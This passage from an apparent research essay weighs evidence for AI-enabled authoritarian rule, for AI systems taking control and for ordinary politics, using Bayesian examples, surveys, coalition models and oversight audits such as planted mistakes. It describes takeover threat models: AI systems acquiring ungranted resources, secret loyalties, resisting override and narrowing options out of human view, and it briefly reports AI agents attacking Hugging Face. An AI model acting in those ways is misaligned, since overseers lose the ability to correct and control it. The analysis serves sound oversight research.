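These figures measure concern, though, rather than probability. Someone who expects the secret police to get better cameras could give the same answer as someone who expects a ruler to do without police, so the figures aren't evidence for rule through AI over ordinary politics.

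AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. But this number covers both an engineered plague and a slow loss of influence, and only the slow loss resembles the AI-in-control reading.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked more specific questions in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and let them revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. The experts who rated "power centralization" gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies took practical precautions. The survey's definition of catastrophe included irreversible authoritarian rule, but also a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which is much easier to reach. Saeri and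 colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, are more relevant to the question. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian, and the median expert expects that number to stay about the same through 2040. But if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will also become authoritarian. In *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the same panel, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Multiplying the two gives about a 6% chance that both happen, but this estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and a commenter on the post argues that the institute misreported the 23%. Rapid AI progress could also bring down a democracy by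 ordinary means, for instance if mass unemployment helped an extremist party win.

Answers also depend on who responds and how the question is worded, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median answer of about 50% to a question that AI researchers had answered with 5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. AI Impacts received replies from only 10% of the researchers it invited, although it argues in its *FAQ* that critics underestimate its method.

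Starting beliefs should also cover a stated time period. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Tom Davidson gave separate estimates of the risk of AI-enabled coups for the next five and the next 30 years. Separate estimates make sense because the robot armies in his scenarios don't exist yet. But he chose to study this risk, so his estimates have a selection problem like the Harvard audience's.

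The 20% starting probability for rule through AI is therefore only a convenient number for the arithmetic below. People who start with different probabilities can still agree on which observations should raise or lower them.

### Eight observations

| Observation | Ordinary politics | Rule through AI | AI in control | Known by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff shrink while repression holds | Rare, because repression needs enforcers | Expected | Expected | Chinese police hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition; American and British immigration agencies are growing |
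| Refusals by officials stop mattering | Refusals still delay or defeat leaders | Leaders quickly get round them | Even a leader's refusal has little effect | Mixed: American judges and Chinese officials have stopped programmes, but the Pentagon replaced most of a supplier's AI within months |
| Governments give up powers after an election or crisis | Common | Rare once AI has replaced staff | Rare, whoever wins | China dropped its health codes and Amsterdam its fraud detector; no known test of a system that had replaced its staff |
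| Public spending falls as the state needs citizens less | Spending follows elections and budgets | Falls once AI replaces workers and soldiers | Falls, or stays high while citizens lose influence | Not seen; Chinese counties made cuts while they still needed workers |
| Access to the strongest AI narrows to a few | Limits end or rivals catch up | One group keeps exclusive access | No clear prediction | Some narrowing, but several companies compete |
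| Leaders cannot override AI systems | They can, at some cost | The ruler can, others cannot | Nobody can | No known case of a government losing this power |
| AI systems gain resources nobody granted | Isolated accidents | Accidents, or secret loyalty to a person | Frequent, and the systems keep their gains | AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but the attack wound down |
| Change follows AI capability more than political events | Change follows elections, wars and coups | Change speeds up after advances in AI | Change speeds up after advances in AI | Democratic decline began before modern AI and still has mainly political causes |

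A smaller police force is evidence for rule through AI only if arrests, censorship and fear stay at the same level, because a country that becomes more peaceful also needs fewer police. The government must also not have moved the work elsewhere. If a police force shrinks from 10,000 to 6,000 while a private security company hires 4,000 guards, the ruler needs as many people as before.

The best test of whether governments still give up powers would be an election won by a party that had promised to shut down a long-running AI system. If the new government shut it down and the work continued, that would be strong evidence for ordinary politics. If it tried and failed because nobody knew how to do the work anymore, the country would have become dependent on the system, regardless of who had wanted that. If it kept the system because it was useful, that would reveal little, since new leaders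 have long used powers they once criticised.

Access to the strongest AI has narrowed in at least one case. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But export controls are a familiar political tool, and Americans could still use the models under this order. An order that reserved the best models for the president's office and one company would be much stronger evidence for rule through AI.

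The few people with access might also be outside the government. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, whose most frequent worries were concentrated power and AI speeding up research out of public view. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything but largely agreed that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector. A powerful company could make rule through AI more likely, but it could also obstruct a president.

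The timing of democratic decline currently favours ordinary politics as the explanation. AI improved quickly in 2025, yet EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) found that democracy stabilised that year after eight years of falling scores. The United States was a clear exception, and the EIU dates its deterioration to Donald Trump's inauguration. Nord and colleagues call the American case the fastest "executive aggrandizement", or expansion of a leader's own power, in modern history. However, the effects of 2025's AI models may not have reached any index yet.

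Only a few of the observations separate the two AI readings. If a president ordered a ministry to stop using an AI system and the ministry could no longer function, that would favour AI control. If the president could switch the system off but courts and generals could not, the president would be ruling through AI. Telling these apart would take a real order, because a leader who never disagrees with his systems never finds out whether he can stop using them.

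### From 20% to 71%

Suppose a government halves its security staff while repression stays as heavy as before. Someone might give this a 30% chance of happening within ten years under rule through AI and a 3% chance under ordinary politics. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, is 10. If they previously put 20% on rule through AI and 80% on ordinary politics, their odds were 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by 10 gives 2.5 to 1, so their probability of rule through AI rises to 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%.

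Counting countries gives the same answer. Of 1,000 imaginary countries, 200 are heading for rule through AI and 800 are not. Of the 200, 60 make the cuts, and of the 800, 24 do. So 60 of the 84 countries that make such cuts, or 71%, are heading for rule through AI.

The 10 is itself a judgement. With a ratio of 3, the belief would rise only to 43%.

AI control also predicts fewer staff, which complicates the result. Suppose 700 of the countries are in ordinary politics, 200 are heading for rule through AI and 100 for AI control, and the cuts have a 3% chance under ordinary politics and a 30% chance under either AI reading. The cuts then happen in 21, 60 and 30 countries, respectively. Seeing them lowers the probability of ordinary politics from 70% to 19%, and raises rule through AI from 20% to 54% and AI control from 10% to 27%. Rule through AI is still twice as probable as AI control, so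 choosing between them would require a different observation, such as whether the leader can still overrule the systems.

### Several reports of one trend

People usually learn about staff cuts from a report, which may be wrong. Suppose that in the original example, with only two readings, a newspaper always reports real cuts but also reports cuts in 5% of the countries that made none. It would then report cuts in 67 of the 200 countries heading for rule through AI and in about 63 of the other 800. One report therefore raises the probability that a country is heading for rule through AI to only 52%.

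Reports of the cuts can at most establish that the cuts happened, and certainty about that would raise the belief to only 71%. Someone who treated three reports of the same cuts as independent evidence would multiply the odds three times by about 4.3, the likelihood ratio of a single report, and wrongly reach 95%. A second newspaper's report would raise the belief from 52% to 70% if the newspaper had checked the facts for itself, but would leave it at 52% if it had copied the first newspaper's article.

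Much of the public evidence is not independent. Several outlets have described Israel's Lavender system, but their accounts of how officers used it rely largely on one investigation and its unnamed sources. Different trends can also share a cause. A budget crisis could shrink both the police and the welfare office in the same year, and multiplying the likelihood ratios for the two cuts would count the crisis twice as evidence for AI-driven control.

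Agreement among forecasters can be misleading too. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about extinction and disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from much of the same text, which may well include news about the surveys, so 241 similar answers provide little more evidence than a handful would.

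### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a more direct measure of lost influence. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would lose that power if any member left. They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

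In a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal majority, so there are ten such majorities. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal majorities of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

A single AI seat has only a fifth of the votes, but it removes six of the ten ways people could decide without AI. With two AI seats, people can still win every vote, but only if all three agree. A rule that people must always hold a majority of seats would still allow this arrangement. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation for decisions about war, infrastructure and democratic government.

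A minimal majority has three members in every row of the table. It would shrink if the government abolished seats instead of giving them to AI. With three members left, two could decide, and with one left, that member could decide alone. Moon and Boudreaux identify the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A dictator who didn't use AI would also fit that description, so the size of the coalition alone can't separate the readings. We also need to know whether the sole member is a person or an AI system, and whether AI made it possible to do without everyone else.

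Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose influence: people leave the group that decides, AI systems join it, or AI shapes the options that reach it. Counting the humans and AI systems in the group would miss the third. If software reduces 50 possible plans to three and five human ministers choose among them, all ten possible three-minister majorities are still human, but none of them can choose the other 47 plans. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three because people wouldn't know which options the AI had excluded.

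It is also harder to map who makes decisions in a ministry than in a committee. An officer who approves every target the software proposes has formal authority, but in practice the software determines the targets. Boudreaux therefore suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Governments could record all of these now. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new model might affect human decisions in the places that use it.

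### Why use of AI doesn't show lost power

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to many proposed measures of disempowerment because they count how much people use AI, not whether it makes them more or less powerful. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, he gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code. They may have lost nothing important, and many people would say they had gained a capable assistant. The same objection applies to the American federal inventories, which only count uses of AI.

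Override rates are ambiguous too. In the earlier example of a targeting system, overrides fell from 92 to five per 1,000 proposals after an upgrade. Most of that fall came from better software, since even perfectly alert officers would have overridden only ten. But officers also missed half of the remaining mistakes, a worrying change that the override rate alone can't show.

Krueger proposes a test that could show whether officials are still in control. Someone sends them a few proposals that they ought to reject and counts how many they approve. A ministry could mix 100 such proposals into its normal work each year and publish how many were approved. Krueger also suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do, and asking them whether they feel in control. Prediction matters because people can have powers on paper without knowing what will happen when they use them. In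 his example, someone who owns a remote control for the universe but doesn't know what the buttons do isn't very powerful.

A commenter on the post thinks planted mistakes would reveal many failures of oversight but not all. Such tests tend to use mistakes the testers expected, and they miss officials who notice an error but keep quiet for fear of legal liability or act too late. Another problem in a repressive state is that the ruler decides which proposals count as mistakes, so officials could pass the test by rejecting everything he dislikes.

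### Existing dashboards

*Tracking AI Influence* is a website that collects indicators and news of AI's growing influence over the economy, culture and the state. It is based on the idea of gradual disempowerment, so it is one of the few dashboards that address the AI-in-control reading. But AI can have influence without control, since a finance ministry that relies heavily on AI forecasts may still be able to ignore them. Krueger's objection applies to any indicator that can't distinguish influence from control.

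*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, presents a pilot index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to AI worsening democratic decline. It combines 29 indicators about AI with 88 about the general health of democracy, grouped under inequality, the information environment, conflict among elites, state capacity and polarisation. Denmark scores highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The top ten are all liberal democracies, which is unsurprising because the index is designed to penalise authoritarian states more heavily for the same level of AI capability.

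The ranking also depends on how the index combines its parts. Snell and colleagues use an ordinary average, which puts New Zealand tenth. With a geometric mean, which is lower when scores are uneven, New Zealand falls to 19th. For two parts scored 90 and 40, the ordinary average is 65 and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 60. A country that scored 64 on both parts would therefore rank below the uneven country by the ordinary average and above it by the geometric mean. Both methods are legitimate, and the choice between them depends on whether strong courts, for example, can make up for a divided public.

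The index treats AI only as a tool, so it can't show AI systems taking control. It also omits AI's role in the executive branch, where AI could replace the officials who now check a president. Snell and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. Their index is mainly useful for finding countries where other conditions favour democratic decline, whatever its cause.

A better dashboard would track a few countries closely. For each security agency and ministry, it would record the number of staff, the share of planted mistakes that officials catch, and whether anyone has reversed an AI decision on appeal. Democracies might publish these figures if their legislatures insisted, but China and Russia almost certainly wouldn't, so the dashboard would have the least data where rule through AI might be most advanced.

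### Evidence that arrives too late

The clearest signs may appear only after people can no longer act on them. Boudreaux argues that lost control might be permanent because AI systems in charge would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. He also doubts that there would be a dramatic moment to warn anyone. Rule through AI has the same problem, because once an automated army has obeyed an illegal order, it is too late for a court to act on the evidence.

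This also means that a lack of decisive signs today is only slightly reassuring. In the example above, halving the security staff had a 30% chance of happening within ten years under rule through AI. If it didn't happen, the belief would fall only from 20% to 15% after ten years, and would hardly change after one.

Snell and colleagues conclude that it is better to look for small early triggers, because AI may make democratic decline harder to reverse. But early signs are weaker evidence, so people who act on them will sometimes be wrong. How much evidence they should wait for depends on the downsides of acting.

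Suppose a city could keep enough trained caseworkers to run its welfare office without AI, at a cost of 20 million euros over ten years. Permanent dependence on the software would do harm that the city values at 500 million, and keeping the staff would halve the risk. The caseworkers are then worth paying for if the chance of dependence is above 8%, because half of 8% of 500 million is 20 million. Banning AI from the office might remove the risk entirely but cost 300 million in lost efficiency, which makes sense only above 60%. The city can therefore keep its caseworkers on the strength of early signs and wait for much stronger ones before considering a ban. (Nobody can put a reliable price on losing democratic control, but a higher price would lower both thresholds.)

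Some precautions could cause what they are meant to prevent. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might prevent a disaster, but it could also leave a government and a few companies in control of the strongest AI. Keeping trained staff, buying from several suppliers and protecting officials who refuse illegal orders carry less of this risk, because they leave more people able to refuse.

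Governments could also look for dependence on AI before it becomes permanent. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office, for example, could try to work without AI for a week. If the office couldn't manage, it could rehire people who still remembered the job. But this test would not reveal a hidden loyalty.
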